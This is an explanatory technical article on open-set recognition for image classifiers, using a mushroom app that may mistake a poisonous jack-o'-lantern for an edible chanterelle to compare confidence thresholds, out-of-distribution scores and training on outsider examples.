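# Classifying safely when dangerous lookalikes lie outside the known classes

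## Why a classifier names things it was never taught

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class on a fixed list, such as a list of bird species or skin conditions. Developers train it on labelled photographs of each class. Most classifiers assign every new photograph to a listed class, even if it shows something else. These are called closed-set classifiers. Open-set recognition is the task of naming inputs from the listed classes correctly and rejecting everything else as unknown. A mushroom app can reject a photograph of a car fairly easily, but it has much more difficulty rejecting a poisonous mushroom that looks like an edible one on its list. Mistaking the poisonous mushroom for the edible one can put someone in hospital.

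An app can name only edible mushrooms, including the golden chanterelle, and a user photographs a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous orange mushroom that is not on its list. The app cannot answer "jack-o'-lantern", so it will return the name of an edible mushroom, and it may well report 99% confidence. People also confuse jack-o'-lanterns with chanterelles. The Northern New England Poison Center warns that the two look alike and come up at the same time of year. The jack-o'-lantern has gills under its cap where the chanterelle has ridges or folds, and it grows in clusters from a single base, but the center says these differences can be hard to tell. A photograph taken from above may show neither. Ohio State University's *Jack-o'-Lantern Mushrooms* describes a call from someone who was about to eat what they thought were golden chanterelles but were in fact jack-o'-lanterns.

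### How scores become percentages

The last stage of a typical classifier produces one raw score for each class on the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score of class $j$, and the sum runs over every class on the list. Each class's probability is its share of that sum, so the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1, leaving none for a mushroom that is missing from the list.

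Suppose the list has three entries, chanterelle, king bolete and giant puffball, and a photograph of a real chanterelle gets invented scores of 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 407.1, so the chanterelle's probability is 403.4/407.1, or 0.991. Now suppose a photograph of a jack-o'-lantern gets 3, −2 and −3. Every score is three points lower because this photograph fits every class on the list less well. The exponentials are 20.09, 0.14 and 0.05, which sum to 20.27, so the chanterelle's probability is again 0.991. Lowering all the scores by the same amount divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Only the differences between scores affect the probability, so it doesn't reflect the drop that might have warned the user.

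The 99% therefore means that the class is the best match on the list, even if the photograph belongs to none of the listed classes. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) write the model's output as $p(y \mid x, y \in C)$, the probability of class $y$ given the photograph $x$ and given that the true class is in the list $C$. That second condition is false for the jack-o'-lantern, so the 99% is not the probability that the photograph shows the named class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes the same problem as a competition that a class can win without adequately matching the photograph.

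A designer could add a "none of these" option. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning gives this option a fixed score of 0, so the level of the other scores begins to matter. The real chanterelle drops slightly, to 0.988, and the jack-o'-lantern to 0.944. A photograph with scores of 0, −5 and −6 would get 0.498, where plain softmax would still give 0.991. But a training set made up only of listed mushrooms contains no photograph for which "none of these" is correct, so training can lower its error simply by pushing the other scores up until the extra option is hardly ever chosen.

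Training also makes high percentages common in general. The usual objective, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so it keeps falling as that probability rises, even after the answer is right. Doubling the chanterelle's scores to 12, 2 and 0 leaves the answer the same but raises the top probability from 0.991 to 0.99995, which lowers the loss. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, had an average confidence of 91% in the digits it named.

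### Outsiders and lookalikes

The known classes are those on the classifier's list. An outsider is an input whose true class is not on the list, and a lookalike is an outsider that closely resembles a known class. Technical papers usually distinguish "near" from "far" out-of-distribution inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, defines these terms by how close an input is to the training examples in the model's internal features. Biological kinship is a poor guide to which inputs are lookalikes. Chanterelles and jack-o'-lanterns belong to different orders of fungi, but they look alike in photographs.

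A classifier can confuse two known classes, such as by calling a bolete a chanterelle. This is an ordinary error, and the usual remedies apply because the correct class is one the classifier knows and the developers have photographs of both species. Low confidence often signals this kind of error. For example, a blurred photograph that could be either species should get middling probabilities for both.

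A classifier can also give a known label to something very unlike any class it was taught, such as calling a car a puffball, though the user of a mushroom app would notice that mistake. The noise experiment shows that nothing in softmax prevents this, but confidence often drops on such inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a small network trained to classify three handwritten digits reliably had low confidence on pictures of clothing.

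When a classifier accepts a lookalike, though, both of those safeguards tend to fail together, because the confidence is high and the user cannot see the error. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes the high confidence to an overlap in the model's internal features. When an outsider's features fall among those of a known class, the model treats it much as it would treat a member. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how training causes this overlap. A classifier learns what it needs to tell the listed classes apart, and training does not require it to learn anything else. Of the three mushrooms in the example, only the chanterelle is orange, so colour may be all the model needs to identify it. Jack-o'-lanterns are also orange, and the Illinois Poison Center gives this shared colour as the reason people mistake them for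 chanterelles.

Li and colleagues therefore distinguish doubt about which listed name fits from doubt about whether any of them fits. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". A blurred photograph of a chanterelle can score high on the first kind of doubt and low on the second, while a sharp photograph of a jack-o'-lantern mushroom can do the reverse.

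### Counting the errors

When a classifier declines to name a class, it makes a refusal, also called abstention or the reject option. The simplest rule is to refuse any input whose confidence score falls below a set threshold. A false acceptance occurs when an input from outside the known classes reaches the threshold and the system assigns it to a known class. The known rejection rate is the share of inputs from known classes that the system wrongly refuses.

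Here are invented results for the mushroom app on 1,200 test photographs.

| What the photograph shows | Named correctly | Given a wrong name from the list | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A species on the list | 860 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A lookalike | – | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A far outsider | – | 6 | 144 | 150 |

The known rejection rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. The false acceptance rate over all outsiders is 36/200, or 18%, which combines 60% for lookalikes (30/50) with 4% for far outsiders (6/150). If the testers had collected 150 lookalikes and 50 far outsiders, the same app's overall false acceptance rate would have been 46%. The developer could still truthfully advertise that when the app names a listed mushroom, the name is correct 96% of the time (860/900).

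Raising the threshold moves photographs from the middle columns into the "refused" column in every row, so false acceptances fall and known rejections rise. An app that refuses everything has no false acceptances, so neither rate means much without the other.

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For this problem, that is the chance that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random outsider. Suppose three known photographs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two outsiders score 0.97 and 0.60. The known photograph scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives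 1.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be high even when the confidences are absurd. The noise that the digit classifier labeled with 91% confidence still gave an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher. AUROC also depends on which outsiders the testers chose, because it averages over them. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.918 for its detection method on Textures, a collection considered far from the known classes, and 0.860 on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose outsiders look much like known classes.

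Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. A standard method, which measures how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, even though people easily tell cats from dogs. Having only three classes makes this an extreme case, but it isolates the cause. Without dogs in the training set, the network did not need to learn the features that distinguish cats from them.

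None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does. The 40 confusions between listed mushrooms are harmless because every listed species is edible, but they would not be if the list included poisonous ones. The six far outsiders are harmless too if they are things nobody would eat, such as cars. The 100 refusals mean some edible mushrooms go uneaten. Nearly all the danger comes from the 30 lookalikes mistaken for listed species, but a developer who tried only to minimize total errors would gain more by reducing the refusals.

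Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024), in *FungiTastic*, a dataset of fungus photographs, note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake means at worst an empty basket. They make the same comparison for snakebite, where needless antivenom is unpleasant but far less serious than leaving a venomous bite untreated.

Even among lookalikes, the harm varies greatly. *Jack o'lantern mushroom poisoning* (1991) describes seven adults who ate the mushroom. All had nausea, vomiting and cramps, spent the night in hospital on intravenous fluids, and went home the next day. A death cap can do much more harm. *Acute Amanita muscaria Toxicity* reports 133,700 mushroom poisonings recorded in the United States from 1999 to 2016, of which 704 were severe and 52 fatal, with misidentification as the main cause. Most such mistakes cause a short illness and a few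 cause death, but a plain error rate would count them the same way.

### The open-set problem

The problem arose early in face recognition, because the person in front of the camera may not be in the database. Evaluators in that field already counted a score as a match only if it reached an operating threshold. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem outside such testing protocols. They distinguished classification, which chooses among given classes, from recognition, which has to pick out a few familiar classes in a much larger space of unfamiliar things. They argued that a recognizer must be able to reject an input as well as return the most likely class.

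Their illustration is a dog detector trained against frogs and birds. The training algorithm draws a boundary between the dogs and the rest, and everything on the dogs' side counts as "dog" however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon lands there. Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from the known data open space, and measured the danger of naming things in it as open space risk:

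$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the system labels an input "dog" and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the open space labelled "dog" and the training dogs. The ratio $R_O(f)$ is the fraction of the "dog" region that no training example supports. Open-set recognition means finding the $f$ that minimizes $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. The first term limits how far the "dog" region extends beyond the training examples, while the second keeps it from shrinking so much that the system rejects real dogs.

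This definition suits raccoons and cars better than jack-o'-lanterns. Open space is defined as far from the training data, but a lookalike's photograph is close to it, so a classifier with almost no open space risk could still accept every jack-o'-lantern. The "openness" score in the same paper also doesn't measure how closely unknown classes resemble known ones. It equals $1 - \sqrt{2T/(E+G)}$ for $T$ training classes, $E$ test classes and $G$ classes to be named. An app trained to name 100 species and tested on 300 classes has an openness of 29%, whether the extra 200 are poisonous mushrooms or makes of car.

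People disagree about how to handle the lookalikes, most sharply over whether a safe system has to model them at all. Some think it doesn't, and would build the best possible classifier for the known classes and have it refuse to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Others think a model can learn to refuse outsiders only from examples, so developers should train it on some, which may be called training outsiders. A third group would list the harm of each answer for each true class in a table called a cost matrix, and have the system give the answer with the least expected harm. A fourth would leave the final identification to physical tests and trained people instead of software. For example, the National Capital Poison Center, in its *wild mushroom warning*, tells foragers never to eat a wild mushroom that an expert has not identified.

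## The case for a good classifier with a confidence threshold

A developer can collect photographs of every species on an app's list, but not of everything else users might photograph, which includes thousands of other fungi. Proponents of this view therefore put all their effort into classifying the listed species well, and have the app refuse any photograph whose score shows a poor fit with them. Any unlisted mushroom should fit badly, so nobody has to predict which ones will turn up.

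The approach is also easy to adopt. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) note in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that developers can add such a score to an existing classifier without retraining it or changing its accuracy on known classes. The same threshold also catches some mistakes among the known classes. In their tests on 56 image classifiers, softmax confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 85% of the time. An app that lists both edible and poisonous species needs to refuse those doubtful cases too. Some specialised outsider detectors don't help with them. GRAM, which compares statistical patterns in a network's internal features, scored 50%, the same as guessing.

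### How the scores work

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier gives to any listed class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. In the earlier example, the real chanterelle and the jack-o'-lantern both got 0.991, so no threshold on this score can accept one and refuse the other.

The maximum logit score skips the softmax step and uses the highest raw score, or logit. The chanterelle's raw scores were 6, 1 and 0 and the jack-o'-lantern's were 3, −2 and −3, so their maximum logits are 6 and 3. A threshold of 4.5 accepts the chanterelle and rejects the jack-o'-lantern.

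The energy score uses all the raw scores. *RankOOD* (2025) defines it as the negative log-sum-exp of the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{o_k}$$

Low energy indicates a familiar input. The chanterelle's energy is −6.01 and the jack-o'-lantern's is −3.01, so energy separates them too. The three scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy. That sum is 6 − 6.009 for the chanterelle and 3 − 3.009 for the jack-o'-lantern, which is −0.009 in both cases. Energy and maximum logit can rank inputs differently when several classes fit about equally well. A photograph with raw scores of 3, 3 and 3 has the same maximum logit as the jack-o'-lantern, but its energy of −4.10 makes it look more familiar.

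We have reason to expect lower raw scores for outsiders. The last layer of a network computes each class's raw score by multiplying the photograph's feature vector, a list of numbers, by that class's weights. Longer vectors, meaning those with numbers of larger magnitude, therefore tend to produce larger scores. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on six classes of everyday images and tracked the average length of its feature vectors for those classes and for four others left out of training. The lengths started out similar, but those of the known classes grew much more during training. They explain this by arguing that longer vectors lower the training loss on easy examples, while shorter ones limit the loss on hard examples that the network may get wrong, and that outsiders resemble the hard examples. The jack-o'-lantern's scores above were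 invented to follow this pattern, and a real one could still score 6, 1 and 0 if the network had learned to use only colour.

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class without any photographs of outsiders. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, describe the steps:

1. Average the features of the correctly classified training photographs in each class.
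2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class.
4. For a new photograph, use the fitted curves to adjust the raw scores of the top few classes and to compute a score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

Suppose the curve gives a 90% chance that the jack-o'-lantern's features are too far from the average chanterelle's for it to be a chanterelle. In a simplified version that adjusts only the top class, 90% of the chanterelle's score of 3 moves to "unknown". The scores become 0.3, −2, −3 and 2.7, and softmax gives "unknown" 91% and chanterelle 8%. But if the jack-o'-lantern's features are as close to the average as an ordinary chanterelle's, almost none of the score moves to "unknown".

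Other scores use distance alone. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues write as:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the photograph's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features of known photographs vary in each direction. A difference from the class average counts for more in directions where known photographs vary little. A difference of two units adds 1 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5. A simpler alternative is the distance to the nearest training photographs. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) notes that this method doesn't assume each class has a bell-shaped distribution.

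Residual scores rely on the fact that the features of known photographs vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The residual is the part of a new photograph's features that lies outside those directions, and its length is the score. If known photographs had two features that were always about equal, a photograph with features (3, 1) would split into (2, 2), which fits the pattern, and (1, −1), which doesn't. Its residual score would be the length of (1, −1), about 1.41. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the residual with the raw scores, so a photograph looks most like an outsider when its residual is large and its raw scores are low.

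Recent methods often combine several signals. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how fragile the classifier's decision is and how consistent its output stays when the image is transformed. It puts all three on a common scale using only known images. It had the best average AUROC in a comparison with 15 other methods under adversarial changes, but was only competitive on ordinary benchmarks.

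### Does a better classifier refuse better?

The best-known support for this view comes from Vaze and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?" Many papers had reported that elaborate methods beat the softmax baseline, but they often didn't report accuracy on the known classes, so the gains might have come from better training.

To check, they trained a small network with three methods on standard image collections, using some classes as known and holding out the rest as outsiders. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for outsiders was 0.95. Differences between the collections probably explain some of this correlation, since handwritten digits are easier than natural photographs for both tasks. But the pattern also held within TinyImageNet, the hardest collection, where longer training, more varied image distortions and other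 standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.689 to 0.830. With these improvements and the maximum logit score, the plain classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks.

They then tested larger networks of several designs on ImageNet, which has 1,000 known classes. The correlation was 0.88 for outsiders similar to the known classes and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

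The theoretical argument relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a new class. The last step is weak because this definition of calibration covers only inputs from known classes. A mushroom classifier could be perfectly calibrated on its listed species and still label every jack-o'-lantern as one of them with 99% confidence, since the calibration calculation doesn't include jack-o'-lanterns.

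Later work found that the correlation doesn't hold in general. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 models that had the same known classes (ImageNet's) and differed only in training method. Averaged over 21 scores and eight sets of outsiders, AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the standard network's level, and then declined slightly. The correlation over all 56 models was 0.04. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also compress the features and narrow the range of the highest raw scores, so known images and outsiders overlap more. A developer who wants the app to refuse well therefore has to test refusal directly.

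### Easy and hard outsiders

Vaze and colleagues also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts outsiders by how closely they resemble the known classes. For birds, they used 100 species from a collection of 200 as the known classes. Each photograph has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the outsider species that share the most attributes with a known species count as hard. They did the same for cars and aircraft, but for ImageNet they used distance in its tree of categories. Networks are usually trained first on ImageNet, which contains birds, so they started the bird network on pictures of places to keep the outsider species new to it.

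The maximum logit score had these AUROCs:

| Known classes | Easy outsiders | Hard outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 |

An AUROC of 0.793 means that when a hard outsider was paired at random with a known bird, the classifier scored the outsider as more familiar about one time in five. The classifier was 86% accurate on the known species. Resemblance to the known classes affected AUROC far more than the number of unknown classes did. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 randomly chosen outsider classes to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the drop from easy to hard outsiders.

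Maximum logit can separate photographs that softmax cannot, as in the mushroom example, but the two performed almost equally overall on lookalikes in the same bird benchmark. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports 0.794 for softmax and 0.793 for maximum logit on the hard outsiders.

### When two predictors have to agree

Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, apply this view to photographs from wildlife cameras. They use BioCLIP 2, a network already trained on images of many species, and leave its features unchanged. Two predictors then use those features. One is an ordinary trained classifier, and the other compares the photograph with the average features of each known class. Each produces a probability for every class, and the system accepts an animal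 as known only if the two sets of probabilities agree closely enough:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{JS})\left(1-\frac{H_1}{\log_2 n}\right)\left(1-\frac{H_2}{\log_2 n}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are their entropies, which measure how evenly each predictor spreads its probability over the $n$ classes. With two classes, lion and hyena, the score is 0.28 if both predictors give lion 90%. It falls to 0.13 if one gives lion 90% and the other gives hyena 90%. If both give each class 50%, the score is 0 even though they agree perfectly, because neither is confident.

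They trained one model on 10 groups of African animals and another on 18 groups found in Sweden, then tested both on about 269,000 images of other animals, including zebras, giraffes and antelopes. The last two columns show the share of these images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known animals.

| Score | AUROC, African | AUROC, Swedish | Accepted, African | Accepted, Swedish |
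|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.931 | 0.912 | 19% | 29% |
| OpenMax | 0.925 | 0.916 | 25% | 21% |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.943 | 14% | 16% |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 | 18% | 58% |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 | 29% | 9% |
| Agreement | 0.934 | 0.954 | 15% | 17% |

PostMax adjusts the raw score by the length of the feature vector, and NNGuide adjusts confidence by the distance to similar known images. Each came first on one dataset and did much worse on the other. Agreement did well on both, but so did ViM, and on the African animals agreement's AUROC was barely higher than softmax's.

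The Swedish test is also easier than it looks. Most of its outsiders are African animals, and Huo and colleagues left out hares and badgers, whose families were among the known classes. The African test includes some lookalikes, such as hartebeest, which resemble wildebeest, a known class, but it has no separate result for them. The two predictors also use the same features. If a hartebeest's features fall among those of wildebeest, both are likely to predict wildebeest, so their agreement adds little protection.

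### Choosing the threshold

A developer can set the threshold without any examples of outsiders. They hold out, say, 1,000 photographs of known species from training, compute a score for each, and set the threshold so that the lowest 50 fall below it. The app should then refuse about 5% of known species in use. Sampling error with 1,000 photographs would usually shift the true rate by no more than about 1.4 percentage points.

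This holds only if users' photographs resemble those set aside. Darker pictures or a different camera could lower the scores of known species and cause many more refusals. The 5% is also an average over all species, so the app could refuse a rare or variable species far more often.

The larger gap is that the procedure doesn't measure false acceptances. With thresholds that kept 95% of known animals, the agreement score accepted 15% to 17% of outsiders in the wildlife study. Li and colleagues used the same 95% rule with 14 networks trained on ImageNet, and scores such as maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy accepted over 60% of outsiders on average. The known rejection rate was the same in both cases, and a developer could not have predicted from the known photographs which result to expect.

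How often a name is wrong depends on how many outsiders people photograph, as well as on the threshold. Suppose an app accepts 95% of photographs of known species and 60% of photographs of outsiders. If 10 of every 1,000 photographs show outsiders, it names about 940 known mushrooms and 6 outsiders, so fewer than 1% of its answers are false acceptances. If 500 of the 1,000 show outsiders, it names 475 known mushrooms and 300 outsiders, so 39% of its answers are false acceptances. Krumpl and colleagues treat the share of outsiders as unknown in the formal version of the problem.

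Some published results also rely on outsiders more than this view suggests. When a score had adjustable settings, Krumpl and colleagues tuned them on a mixture of outsiders and images from the known classes, as benchmark studies often do. A developer who has only photographs of the known classes might choose worse settings and get worse results.

### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

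Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the score will not solve the problem. Softmax-type scores measure only uncertainty about which known class fits, while distance scores measure only how unusual the features are.

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features distinguish known images from outsiders. They took features from networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on them, using labels that showed which images were outsiders. Even with these labels, which a deployed system would not have, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder outsiders from the known images. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features, but it is an estimate, since a more complex classifier might have found a difference that a linear one missed. The error shrank in larger networks trained on more data, but it was still over 5% in the largest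 they tested.

It can also be hard to tell which features will help detect outsiders without seeing examples of them. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular set of outsiders, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. Hybrid methods, which combine distance with softmax confidence, helped in some tests but not in others.

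The scores can also fail by making known images look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects at once, so the classifier's confidence is split among known classes. Li and colleagues found that the scores distinguished these photographs from images outside the known classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The most fundamental part of the objection is mathematical. Even with a perfect description of the known classes, deciding correctly takes some idea of where the outsiders are. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. It averages 0 among known inputs and 2 among outsiders, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Values of −2 and 2 are equally unusual for a known input, so a score based only on known data treats them the same. But if known inputs and outsiders are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times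 as likely to come from an outsider as from a known input, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from a known input.

Defenders can answer that nobody has training examples that represent the outsiders the system will meet. Li and colleagues themselves say that an "anything else" class works only with such examples, and that expecting to have them is often unrealistic. A score can also be useful without directly measuring whether an input is an outsider, provided it tends to be lower for outsiders. Wang and colleagues found that maximum logit and energy did so fairly consistently across many benchmarks, and Li and colleagues accept that simple scores remain competitive with more complex ones.

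Another reply is that the network that confused dogs with cats had learned only three classes. Vaze and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on many bird species can reasonably be expected to learn what distinguishes bird species, including ones it has never seen. By the same reasoning, an app that lists hundreds of mushrooms, some with gills and some with ridges, has to learn to tell gills from ridges even if the jack-o'-lantern is not on the list. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps.

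This is probably the strongest defence, but it is incomplete. The bird classifier had 100 species to learn from and still misranked about a fifth of the hard pairs. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores added to a finished classifier often stop improving when outsiders closely resemble known classes. As Bisgin and colleagues point out, such scores cannot correct for overlap between a network's features for known and unknown classes.

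## The case for training on examples from outside the list

Supporters of a second view want to change the network's features by including outsiders in its training. A developer of the mushroom app would add photographs of jack-o'-lantern mushrooms to the training set, labeled as examples to refuse.

### The factor that softmax leaves out

The probability that a photograph $x$ shows class $k$ is the product of two others:

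$$P(k \mid x) = P(k \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

Softmax estimates only the first factor. The second is the probability that the photograph shows something on the list. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this product to compare methods of detecting outsiders, and Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p(x \mid \text{known})}{(1-\pi)\,p(x \mid \text{known}) + \pi\,p(x \mid \text{outsider})}$$

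Here $\pi$ is the share of all inputs that are outsiders. The densities $p(x \mid \text{known})$ and $p(x \mid \text{outsider})$ describe how often photographs like $x$ appear in each group.

Suppose the app's softmax gives a photograph 0.99 for chanterelle, and 3,000 of every 10,000 user photographs show outsiders. If photographs like this one make up 1% of each group, there are 70 among the known species and 30 among the outsiders. The second factor is then 70/100, or 0.7, and the true probability of a chanterelle is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. If such photographs are a hundred times rarer among outsiders than among known species, there are 0.3 among the outsiders instead of 30, and the true probability is about 0.99. The table adds a case in which they are ten times more common among outsiders, as they might be if many users photograph jack-o'-lanterns.

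| Density of outsiders at $x$, compared with known inputs | 5% of inputs are outsiders | 30% of inputs are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Ten times | 0.65 | 0.19 |

The photograph and the softmax output are the same in all six rows. To tell which row applies, a developer has to know how often examples from outside the list look like the one in the photograph. For a chanterelle, that requires knowing about its lookalikes.

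Changing $\pi$ raises or lowers $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ for every photograph without changing how the photographs rank, so it affects where the threshold should be but not AUROC. The ratio of the two densities determines the ranking.

### What a refusal rule takes for granted

A rule can depend on an assumption about outsiders even when it doesn't refer to them explicitly. One natural rule is to fit a model of $p(x \mid \text{known})$ and refuse any photograph with a low density. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this ranks inputs in the same order as the best possible detector would if all outsiders were uniform noise, in which every combination of pixels is equally likely. That assumption doesn't fit a mushroom app, because we don't expect its users to upload noise.

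The rule can fail badly on real images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fitted a density model to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.158, far worse than guessing, because it gave most of the house numbers a higher density than its training photographs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this is unsurprising. If known inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outsiders cluster tightly around 0, the outsiders are where the density of known inputs is highest. For the same reason, the rule would accept a lookalike that resembles the average chanterelle more than most chanterelles do.

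They recommend the ratio of the two densities instead. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, refusing on this ratio gives the fewest false acceptances for any chosen rate of rejecting known-class inputs. But $p(x \mid \text{outsider})$ is unknown, so a developer needs a substitute. One method described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses a second density model of the background alone and subtracts its log-density from that of the first. In a mushroom photograph, that could stop ordinary leaf litter from making an unfamiliar fungus look familiar.

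Zhang and Wischik show that even the familiar softmax rule, which refuses an input when the class probabilities are spread evenly, is equivalent to using the density ratio if outsiders are most common, relative to known inputs, where those probabilities are most even. This assumption fits a blurred photograph better than a sharp one of a jack-o'-lantern.

The calculation shows that no refusal rule can be best for every kind of outsider, so a developer who knows which kinds are dangerous has a reason to use that knowledge. The argument is still limited, because a rule can do well on outsiders for which it isn't ideal. Almost any score can also be rewritten as a density ratio by inventing outsiders to suit it, and Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what the outsiders implied by softmax would look like.

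### Losses for training outsiders

The most direct method is to add an "other" class and label every training outsider with it. The earlier "none of these" option failed because it was not the correct answer for any training photograph, whereas "other" is the correct answer for every training outsider. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the network's probability for chanterelle becomes the full product $P(k \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$, and its probability for "other" becomes $1 - P(\text{known} \mid x)$. Both results assume that outsiders are distributed as they are in the training data, but the outsiders that users photograph may be distributed differently.

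Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds no class. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes whenever it sees an outsider. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outsider}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\right]$$

where $f_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outsiders (0.5 in the image experiments). The jack-o'-lantern that got raw scores of 3, −2 and −3 would have an outsider loss of 3.68. If the network gave each of the three classes one third, the loss would fall to 1.10, its minimum. A threshold on the highest probability could then refuse the photograph.

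Bitterwolf and colleagues also showed that, under ideal conditions, this loss produces $P(\text{known} \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, \text{known}) + (1 - P(\text{known} \mid x))/K$. Because the training outsiders supply information about density, a three-class app would now report 0.79 for the photograph with a softmax score of 0.99 if the densities were equal, and still 0.99 if outsiders were a hundred times sparser.

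Hendrycks and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and briefly trained them further with outside images from a huge web collection, after removing the CIFAR photographs from it. They then tested the networks on other sets of outside images. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 0.649 to 0.922.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the same treatment of outsiders under the name entropic open-set loss, and added a second stage. They object that a single "other" class forces the network to gather all outsiders, however different, in one region of its features. (A hierarchical outlier loss developed for skin images responds to the same difficulty by giving training outsiders several classes.) Their objectosphere loss uses the length of the feature vector, which already tends to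 be shorter for outsiders, and exaggerates the difference:

$$J_R = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outsider} \end{cases}$$

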